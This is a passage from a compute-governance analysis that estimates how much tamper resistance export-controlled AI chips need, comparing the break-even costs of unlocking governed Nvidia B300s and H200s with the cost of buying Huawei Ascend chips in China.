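The fixed cost K becomes less important as the number of chips grows. A method that costs $100 million to develop adds $100,000 to the cost of each of 1,000 chips, but only $1,000 to each of 100,000. If the method costs nothing to apply and destroys no chips, the largest K worth paying is

K = N × break-even tampering cost

The table applies this to several of the results above. The last column shows how many chips a buyer would have to unlock to justify spending $1 billion on a method.

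| Case | Break-even per chip | Largest K, 1,000 chips | Largest K, 10,000 chips | Largest K, 100,000 chips | Chips that justify $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 or 950DT, card prices, FP4 | $211,000 | $211 million | $2.1 billion | $21 billion | 4,700 |
| B300 or 950DT, card prices, bandwidth | $35,000 | $35 million | $345 million | $3.5 billion | 29,000 |
| B300 or 950DT, full cost, training | $443,000 | $443 million | $4.4 billion | $44 billion | 2,300 |
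| B300 or 950DT, full cost, decode | $63,000 | $63 million | $635 million | $6.3 billion | 15,800 |
| H200 or 910C, full cost, prefill | $2,000 | $2 million | $21 million | $206 million | 490,000 |

The $1 billion matches the threat model in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025), which aims to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips. The main adversary is a well-funded group outside government, such as a clandestine project with $1 billion and considerable hardware expertise. If the project spent the whole sum on a tampering method for 10,000 chips, it would spend $100,000 per chip. That would be worthwhile for training, where the break-even is $443,000, but not for decode, where it is $63,000.

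A $1 billion budget probably has to cover the chips too, though. Buying and running 10,000 B300s for four years costs $857 million, which leaves $143 million for tampering, or $14,300 per chip. For a project with a fixed budget, the more useful question is whether tampering or domestic chips would give it more computing. The two are equal when

K = budget × (1 − 1 ÷ substitution ratio)

With $1 billion, the project could spend up to $426 million on a method of unlocking B300s for decode, or $838 million for training, before 950DTs became the better choice. At those limits it would have about 6,700 unlocked B300s for decode or 1,900 for training, fewer than the 10,000 in Petrie's security goal.

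A government would have a larger budget and could spread the method over more chips. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a state openly breaking a treaty might assign thousands of technical experts to look for flaws and exploit them across its whole fleet. At an assumed $150,000 each, 3,000 experts cost $450 million a year. One year of their work would pay for itself if the method were used on about 7,100 B300s for decode, or about 1,000 for training.

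These sums assume that the method is certain to work. If it has only a one in four chance of working, the buyer should spend at most a quarter as much on it, since the buyer will still have to buy domestic chips if it fails. For 10,000 chips used for decode, the limit falls from $635 million to about $160 million.

But a specialist could unlock chips for many customers, so N should be the number of chips in the country with the same flaw. If the roughly 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong were governed chips, and their buyers' alternative was to run decode on 950DTs, a method that unlocked all of them would be worth up to $24 billion. No realistic research cost would deter someone from developing it, and if they published it, K would be close to zero for everyone else.

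*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that without a major effort, which could mean replacing millions of chips, on-chip mechanisms will probably have irreparable design flaws of this kind that let users circumvent them. A manufacturer can sometimes fix a flaw in firmware and force the buyer to pay for a new way around the mechanism, but it can't change the silicon in chips it has already sold.

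Designers can also limit how many chips one discovery affects. Petrie suggests giving different batches of chips different authorisation keys, so that a stolen key unlocks only one batch. If 100,000 B300s came in ten equal batches, one stolen key would be worth at most $635 million to a decode buyer, compared with $6.3 billion if all the chips shared a key.

### Work repeated on every chip

If unlocking each B300 takes $70,000 of work, a decode buyer whose alternative is the 950DT gains nothing from tampering, however large its fleet. If the buyer could instead reuse one method at no cost per chip, K would have to be $63 million to deter tampering with a fleet of 1,000 chips and $6.3 billion for 100,000.

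Petrie's design is meant to maximize the work needed to tamper with each chip. It places thousands of small security blocks throughout the chip, each of which disables an essential part of the chip's operation unless the block has recently received a valid licence. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up only about 0.5% of an H100's area. The blocks share no secret, and an attacker would have to defeat each one separately without damaging the logic around it.

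If the break-even costs are spread over 10,000 blocks, the work on each block would have to cost only $6 to deter the decode buyer and $44 to deter the training buyer.

Having many blocks also raises the share of chips destroyed. If work on each block independently has a probability p of ruining the chip, the chip survives work on n blocks with probability (1 − p)^n. Even if p is one in 10,000, 37% of chips would survive work on 10,000 blocks. Unlocking one B300 would then use up about $109,000 of chips, $69,000 more than the price of one. That exceeds the decode break-even before counting any labour.

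Petrie says in one passage that the attacker must circumvent every block and in another that a majority is enough. The difference matters because with 5,000 blocks, 61% of chips would survive and the losses would add only $26,000 per unlocked chip. The calculation also fails if one design flaw affects every block, because the buyer would then not have to work on each block separately. Petrie therefore proposes using several different block designs in each chip.

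*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares this approach with a single guarantee processor, which monitors the chip from inside a sealed enclosure. The single processor is easier to protect physically, but it is also a single point of failure, because a buyer has only one component to overcome. The buyer would still have to open each enclosure, so this is a per-chip cost too. Ansari classes on-chip metering, which includes both designs, as still requiring research and development, so neither has a measured tampering cost.

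Some costs fall between K and m. Petrie and Aarne write that the scale of hardware attacks depends on the success rate, the availability of equipment, and the time and cost of each modification. Suppose a machine that can modify the chips costs $5 million and takes a week per chip. Over four years it handles 208 chips, at about $24,000 each. A buyer who wants 10,000 chips within a year needs about 190 machines, which cost nearly $1 billion, or $96,000 per chip if the machines have no later use. These figures are illustrative, but they show that a slow process can be effective protection against a buyer who needs many chips quickly.

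The required tampering cost also depends on how many chips an enclosure holds. Petrie and Aarne consider enclosures around anything from one chip to a whole rack or more, and note that an attacker who defeats a larger one gets several chips at once. To impose $63,000 per chip, an enclosure around a rack of 72 B300s would have to cost $4.6 million to defeat.

No one has published a reliable value of m to compare with these targets. Petrie and Aarne think state attackers can probably compromise the best current enclosures, but say the marginal cost per device is hard to estimate.

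### Why more resistance eventually stops helping

Once the cost of tampering exceeds a buyer's break-even, raising it further has no effect on that buyer. A decode buyer who wants the work of one B300 without usage limits pays $85,700 if there is no lock. If the lock costs $30,000 to defeat, the buyer tampers and pays $115,700 in total. If it costs more than $63,000 to defeat, the buyer switches to 950DTs and pays $149,000. Raising the cost of tampering from $70,000 to $700,000 therefore changes neither the buyer's choice nor the buyer's cost.

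Tamper resistance below the break-even still costs the buyer money, but it leaves tampering cheaper than buying domestic chips. The lock then works like a tax on unrestricted use. This may be worthwhile because a buyer with a fixed budget gets less computing, but it isn't a reliable way to enforce the rules.

A designer usually can't tell which buyer will end up with a chip. A lock that costs $100,000 to defeat is more than strong enough against a decode buyer who could use 950DTs instead, but far too weak against a training buyer with the same alternative. To deter both, the designer has to meet the higher figure. Overestimating the cost of domestic chips makes the lock stronger than necessary, while underestimating it means buyers will tamper.

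A buyer also won't pay more for computing than it is worth. If W is the value of the work that one governed chip could do without restrictions, the break-even is the smaller of R × C and W, minus the governed chip's full cost. Rental prices give a rough idea of W. *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026) reports that renting a B300 in the United States cost $7.19 an hour in late November, down from $7.72 in October. At the November price, the 28,000 hours assumed here would cost about $201,000.

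At that value, a laboratory would not spend $528,000 on 950DTs to replace one B300 for training. It would do less training. The most it would spend on tampering is $201,000 − $85,700, or about $115,000, which is far below the $443,000 in the table. The higher figure applies only to a laboratory that values the work at more than two and a half times the US rental price. (Buyers with a cheaper route than domestic chips, such as smuggled ones, also have a lower break-even, as the next section explains.)

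### How rationed supply raises the break-even

A shortage of domestic chips makes the buyer's alternative to tampering more expensive, so the lock has to be stronger. The break-even rises by more than the price of a domestic chip does, because the buyer needs several domestic chips to replace each governed one. On paper specifications, every $1,000 added to the price of a 950DT raises the break-even against a B300 by $6,750 for FP4 and by $2,000 for bandwidth. If the next 950DT costs $50,000 because Huawei has to buy grey-market memory for it, the break-even on card prices rises from $211,000 to $298,000 for FP4 and from $35,000 to $60,000 for bandwidth.

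Rationing can also force a buyer onto a worse chip even if prices don't change. For prefill, a buyer who can get 910Cs has a break-even of $45,000 against a B300. If the 910Cs run out, the break-even rises to $84,000 with 950PRs, or to $267,000 if only 950DTs are left. A lock designed around the break-even for the cheapest Ascend would fail once that chip ran out.

Large fleets make this more likely. Replacing 10,000 B300s in decode takes about 23,500 950DTs, or 7% of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Replacing 100,000 takes 73% of them. For training, replacing 100,000 B300s would take 833,000 950DTs, more than twice the output expected for the year. The figures for the largest fleets in the table above therefore understate what a method is worth, because no buyer could get that many cards at the quoted price.

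Suppliers also treat customers differently. Reuters reported in September that Iluvatar CoreX had doubled its shipments to ByteDance this year, to 100,000 chips. ByteDance's break-even may therefore be close to the figure calculated from list prices, while a small firm with no allocation has a much higher one.

If the buyer has to wait for domestic chips, the lost earnings count toward C. At the earnings implied by Bernstein's figures, a three-month delay costs about $18,300 per card, or $43,000 for the 2.35 cards that replace a B300 in decode. This raises the break-even from $63,000 to $106,000. If tampering also takes three months, the two delays cancel out.

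When no more domestic chips are available at any price, only W, not R × C, limits what the buyer would pay. Suppose a company wants the decode work of 10,000 B300s but can get only 10,000 950DTs, enough to replace 4,250 B300s. Without tampering, it would have to give up the work of the other 5,750. At the US rental value, unlocking is worth $115,000 for each of those 5,750 and $63,000 for each of the 4,250 that the 950DTs could replace. The largest K worth paying therefore rises from $635 million to about $930 million, even though the price of a 950DT hasn't changed.

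In China, W is probably higher. 财经杂志's *倒卖B300* (2026) reports that dealers in Shenzhen asked 5.5 to 7 million yuan for an eight-chip B300 server in April, and at least 17 million yuan ($2.5 million) on 10 October. The October price is $317,000 per chip, about $248,000 more than the US price. A buyer willing to pay that would also spend up to $248,000 per chip to unlock governed servers sold at the US price, about four times the ordinary decode break-even. According to 方, the quoted server price had reached $3 million by December, which would raise the maximum unlocking spend to $306,000 per chip.

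Asking prices may overstate what buyers pay. One broker interviewed by 财经杂志 had spent two months looking for B300s without completing a sale, and resellers told the *South China Morning Post*, which 方 cites, that the servers were out of stock. But rents are consistent with high asking prices. B300 rents in China have risen by nearly 10% since mid-November, while American rents have fallen.

Demand for domestic chips is also growing. 方 cites a Reuters report that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving their 2027 hardware budgets towards Chinese chips. If Huawei's memory supply grows more slowly than these orders, smaller buyers will find it harder to get Ascends, and a lock that would deter them from tampering with a governed chip today may be too weak next year.

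## When domestic chips are the wrong benchmark

The break-even figures assume that a buyer compares a governed chip with Huawei's on cost alone, can run its work on either, and has no cheaper source of unrestricted computing. Each assumption fails for some buyers in China. Depending on which one fails, the lock may need to be weaker or stronger than the figures suggest.

### What a domestic purchase is worth to Beijing

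The Chinese government may want Chinese companies to buy Huawei's chips even when they cost more. Each order gives Chinese engineers experience in making and programming the chips, and makes the country less dependent on a supplier that Washington can cut off. If the government values these benefits at b dollars per card, the card's net cost to the government is C − b. The break-even tampering cost then falls by R × b, because it takes R cards to replace one governed chip.

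The table applies this to a B300 and the 950DTs that would replace it, at full four-year cost.

| Value of each domestic purchase (b) | Decode | Prefill | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $63,000 | $267,000 | $443,000 |
| $10,000 | $40,000 | $211,000 | $359,000 |
| $20,000 | $16,000 | $155,000 | $276,000 |
| $37,300, the full card price | −$24,000 | $59,000 | $132,000 |

The break-even reaches zero for decode when b is about $27,000, but for training it stays well above zero even if the government treats the cards as free.

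Beijing hasn't published a value for b, but its handling of the H200 suggests a range. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites a report that officials would let companies buy limited numbers of H200s for training but wanted them to prioritise Chinese processors for inference. Replacing an H200 with 950DTs costs about $40,000 more for decode ($28,000 per 950DT) and $159,000 more for training ($48,000 per 950DT). If Beijing weighed only cost against the benefits of domestic purchases, its policy implies a b between $28,000 and $48,000. With 910Cs as the alternative, the same reasoning gives $7,000 to $13,000. Both ranges are probably too high, since Beijing also had security reasons for keeping H200s out.

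Subsidies are harder to interpret. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls China's chip development "deeply subsidized" and says a Shanghai state investor led the launch of the chip designer Biren. But money given to a chipmaker may already have lowered its card prices, so subtracting it from C would count it twice. Only a payment to the buyer reduces C further. If a local government paid a fifth of the price of each 950DT, the decode break-even would fall from $63,000 to $46,000.

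A domestic purchase also brings much smaller benefits during a shortage, because a company that buys one more 950DT mostly takes it from another Chinese company. Huawei gains no extra experience from the sale, so b is close to zero for that purchase even if the government values the industry highly.

A private company also has no reason to count b unless the government pays it to buy domestic chips or orders it to. Li (2026) reports in *China's AI chip buyers turn from Nvidia to local suppliers* that Chinese companies are moving more of their accelerator spending to domestic firms. This shift could reflect official pressure, but companies would do the same if they couldn't get Nvidia's chips. A designer should therefore subtract b only when the likely tamperer is the state and Huawei has chips to spare.

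### Whether anyone would buy a governed chip

The Chinese government has objected to the features that would make a chip governed. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) quotes the regulator's claim that Nvidia had "mature" technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia denied having backdoors that would allow remote access or control.

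A governed chip would openly contain some of the features that Nvidia denied its chips had. In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that Beijing had also denounced the Chip Security Act and two related measures.

Beijing has been cautious about the H200 even without such features. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reports that companies had to tell officials how many chips they needed and why, and that total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000. It attributes this caution to fears about cybersecurity and a desire to protect the domestic chip industry. A governed chip would make the cybersecurity fears worse.

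Some Americans would also refuse the sale. Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* supports easier exports of chips with security features to allied and neutral countries, but not to China or Russia, because a determined state might circumvent those features.

If both governments allow the sale, the chip still has to be worth buying for its permitted uses. Suppose the rules leave the buyer with a share f of the chip's useful work. An honest buyer, meaning one who doesn't intend to tamper, chooses the governed chip only if

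f × R × C ≥ full cost of the governed chip

This means f must be at least 1 divided by the substitution ratio. For decode, a governed B300 has to retain 57% of its useful work to compete with 950DTs, or 82% to compete with 910Cs. For prefill, a governed H200 has to retain 96% to compete with 910Cs, which leaves almost no room for restrictions.

Fear of a remote shutdown also lowers f. If a buyer expects a 20% chance of a permanent shutdown at the end of each year, the chip provides an average of 2.95 years of work out of four, or 74%. At that level it can still compete with 950DTs for decode, but not with 910Cs.

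Beijing's resistance may weaken when companies need chips badly. The Straits Times reports that soaring demand helped persuade officials to allow some H200s in. AsiaOne reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's export-compliant RTX Pro 5500 cards, with a total list price of over $35 billion, so Chinese companies still want American hardware.

A different design might also ease the security concern. Petrie and Aarne propose open-source governing hardware that third parties can check for hidden surveillance or control. Beijing could then verify that the chip does only what its published rules allow, although it might still object to a foreign government having any say in those rules.

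If nobody buys governed chips, they need no tamper resistance, but they also give their seller no influence over how Chinese companies use computing. If only some buyers refuse, the designer shouldn't weaken the tamper resistance. The restrictions matter only to buyers who would leave them in place, so as more of those buyers stay away, likely tamperers make up a larger share of the rest.

### Work that cannot move to domestic chips

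Some buyers couldn't use Huawei's chips for a particular job even if they could afford them. A training run may have a deadline, need a larger cluster than Huawei can supply, or depend on years of code written for Nvidia's software. AsiaOne's report on the Hong Kong stockpile describes the H200 as particularly useful for training when combined with that software. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) quotes analysts who thought Beijing was admitting H200s to temporarily relieve a training bottleneck.

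To finish a run the size of Pangu Ultra's in 90 days, a laboratory would need about 1,400 B300s or 11,800 950DTs, compared with the 8,192 Ascends that Huawei used for the original. A run ten times as large would need about 118,000 950DTs to finish in the same time, over a third of the number that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year. The laboratory would probably need even more than that, because chips in larger clusters tend to spend more time waiting for each other.

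Often, though, work can be moved to domestic chips, but only at great expense. If porting the smaller run's code took six months and the delay cost the laboratory $100 million in revenue, that would add about $71,000 to the cost of replacing each B300. The break-even for training would rise from $443,000 to a little over $510,000, if the work was worth that much to the laboratory.

If the work can't move to domestic chips, cheap Ascends wouldn't reduce the buyer's incentive to tamper with an imported chip. The most the buyer would pay to unlock the chip then depends only on the value of the work, as it does when domestic chips run out. At US rental prices that limit is $115,000 per B300, but a laboratory racing to release a model might value the work at several times as much.

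A buyer that already runs decode on unrestricted H200s may be able to avoid this problem by moving decode to 950DTs and using the H200s for training, without porting any training code. Matching one B300 in training takes about 2.5 H200s, and replacing those in decode takes about 3.6 950DTs, at a four-year cost of $226,000. Subtracting the B300's $85,700 leaves a break-even of about $140,000, less than a third of the $443,000 for training on 950DTs directly.

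Beijing encourages this division of work by preferring Chinese chips for inference and H200s for training, but it is limited by the number of unrestricted chips a company owns. According to AsiaOne, some internet companies received about 10,000 H200s each. If one of them moved decode off all of its H200s, it would free as much training capacity as about 4,000 B300s provide. A designer worried about larger projects, or about new laboratories with no Nvidia chips, can't rely on this.

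### When another source is cheaper

A buyer who can get unrestricted Nvidia chips for less than equivalent domestic chips will weigh the cost of tampering against the price of the Nvidia chips. The cost of domestic chips is then only an upper limit on how expensive a lock has to make tampering.

At the end of October, a seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, or about $112,000 per chip, according to AsiaOne's report on the Hong Kong stockpile. Building costs, electricity and upkeep bring the four-year cost to about $127,000. The table compares this with the cost of the 950DTs needed for the same work, and subtracts $49,700 for an officially sold H200 to get the break-even.

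| Work | Cost on 950DTs | Cost on an unofficial H200 | Break-even, domestic chips only | Break-even, either source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | $209,000 | $127,000 | $159,000 | $78,000 |
| Prefill | $139,000 | $127,000 | $90,000 | $78,000 |
| Decode | $90,000 | $127,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |

The unofficial chip halves the requirement for training but doesn't affect decode, where the 950DT is cheaper. Beyond $78,000, a stronger lock on an H200 would mostly send training buyers to dealers. To reduce unrestricted computing further, a government has to act against the dealers.

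Supply from these channels is limited, though. People who spoke to Reuters, cited by AsiaOne, said only small quantities of H200s had reached the mainland through intermediaries. A buyer who needs ten chips may be able to get them at the quoted price, but one who needs 100,000 probably can't, so the domestic figure still applies to the rest of its order.

Overseas rentals may also become unavailable to Chinese buyers. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports a 51% non-Chinese quota for Nvidia's cloud partners and a shortage of both rental and export-compliant cards. If these sources close during a governed chip's lifetime, a lock designed around their prices will be too weak. One based on the cost of domestic chips will still work, although it may be stronger than needed to deter some buyers.

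### Choosing a safety margin

Uncertainty about relative utilisation alone puts a B300's decode break-even anywhere from $48,000 to $168,000. The designer has to choose a strength within that range, and choosing one that is too high has very different consequences from choosing one that is too low.

Buyers can profitably unlock every chip of that kind if the lock is too weak, but a lock that is too strong makes the chip cost more than necessary and may worsen its performance. Petrie and Aarne's design goals include low power consumption, little effect on the links between chips, and few false alarms.

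False alarms are especially costly for a chip that disables itself. If 1% of $40,000 B300s destroyed themselves by mistake over their lifetime, the loss would average $400 per chip. That would use up a 1% protection budget, and buyers would also have to deal with unexpected failures.

A designer can weigh the two errors by adding the cost of protection to the expected harm from choosing too weak a lock:

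expected loss = cost of protection + probability that the break-even exceeds the lock's strength × harm per unlocked chip

The next table applies this to three locks for a B300 whose buyers want it for decode. Protection costs 2%, 5% and 20% of the chip's price, based on Petrie and Aarne's rough guesses about what developers would tolerate. The strengths and probabilities are purely illustrative.

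| Tampering cost imposed | Cost of protection | Chance it is too low | Expected loss if harm is $10,000 | Expected loss if harm is $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $70,000 | $800 | 45% | $5,300 | $45,800 |
| $100,000 | $2,000 | 20% | $4,000 | $22,000 |
| $170,000 | $8,000 | 5% | $8,500 | $13,000 |

The middle lock is best if an unlocked chip does $10,000 of harm, and the strongest lock is best if the chip does $100,000. The strongest lock costs $6,000 more than the middle one and is 15 percentage points less likely to fail, so it is worth the extra money if the harm exceeds $6,000 ÷ 0.15, or $40,000. A government may not be able to estimate the harm exactly, but it can probably judge whether the harm would exceed the price of the chip.

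The harm from a failed lock also depends on what could be imported without it. In 2025, Burga proposed letting firms in certain countries import up to 200 H100-equivalents a year under a licence exception, and up to the existing cap of 1,700 only if the additional chips had certified security features. If those features failed, the firms would get no more unrestricted computing than the existing rules already allowed. But a governed B300 sold to China could add to the country's unrestricted computing if it were unlocked, which justifies a larger margin.

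When a product has many kinds of buyers, the designer should start with the one who has the most to gain from tampering among those the lock is meant to deter. The designer should then apply any limit set by the value of the work and choose a figure near the top of that buyer's break-even range. Cheaper sources should lower the figure only if they are likely to remain available in the quantities that buyer needs. The range should also cover the chip's whole life, since a memory shortage in its second year could raise the break-even above today's figure.

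The margin is safer if it comes from work that the tamperer has to repeat on every chip, because the cost per chip then doesn't fall if buyers unlock more chips than the designer expected. Burga's draft rule gives time or cost "proportional to the number of items" as an example of adequate resistance.

If protection slows a governed H200 by more than 4%, an honest buyer who could run prefill on 910Cs would do better with the domestic chip. This sets the upper limit on protection, because a greater slowdown loses the customers whose use the chip was meant to govern.

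*Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (CNAS, 2023) proposed random inspections of exported chips, which would add some deterrence without changing the chips. If 10,000 out of a million chips were missing, about 229 inspections would have a 90% chance of finding at least one missing, because the chance that n inspections all find nothing wrong is 0.99^n. Inspecting that many twice a year would cover about one chip in 2,000. CNAS estimated the cost at about $11 million a year, or $11 per exported chip.

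The inspectors would also look for signs of tampering, so the programme would make tamper-evident chips more useful outside China. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues more broadly for combining limits on computing with controls on access to models and cloud services, since evading all of them at once is harder. Other controls justify a designer's choice of a smaller margin only if they would still work after the buyer had unlocked the chip.

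### Checking someone else's estimate

These questions help to judge a published figure for the tamper resistance a governed chip needs:

- Which two chips does it compare, for what work and in what number format? A figure for FP4 prefill says little about training.
- Does the domestic price come from a sale, a quote or an estimate of manufacturing cost, and could the buyer get more chips at that price?
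- Are the performance figures measured on the same model, with similarly recent software on both chips?
- Does the governed chip's price assume a legal sale? A smuggler's price makes the required lock look too weak.
- Are servers, networks and electricity included for both chips?
- Is the buyer a company or a state? If the estimate credits domestic purchases with political value, check that it hasn't already counted the same benefit as a subsidy.
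- Does it consider what the work is worth and whether the buyer has a cheaper source?
- How many chips share the cost of developing a tampering method?
- Would the recommended lock still be strong enough if the domestic chip cost 30% more or did 30% less work?
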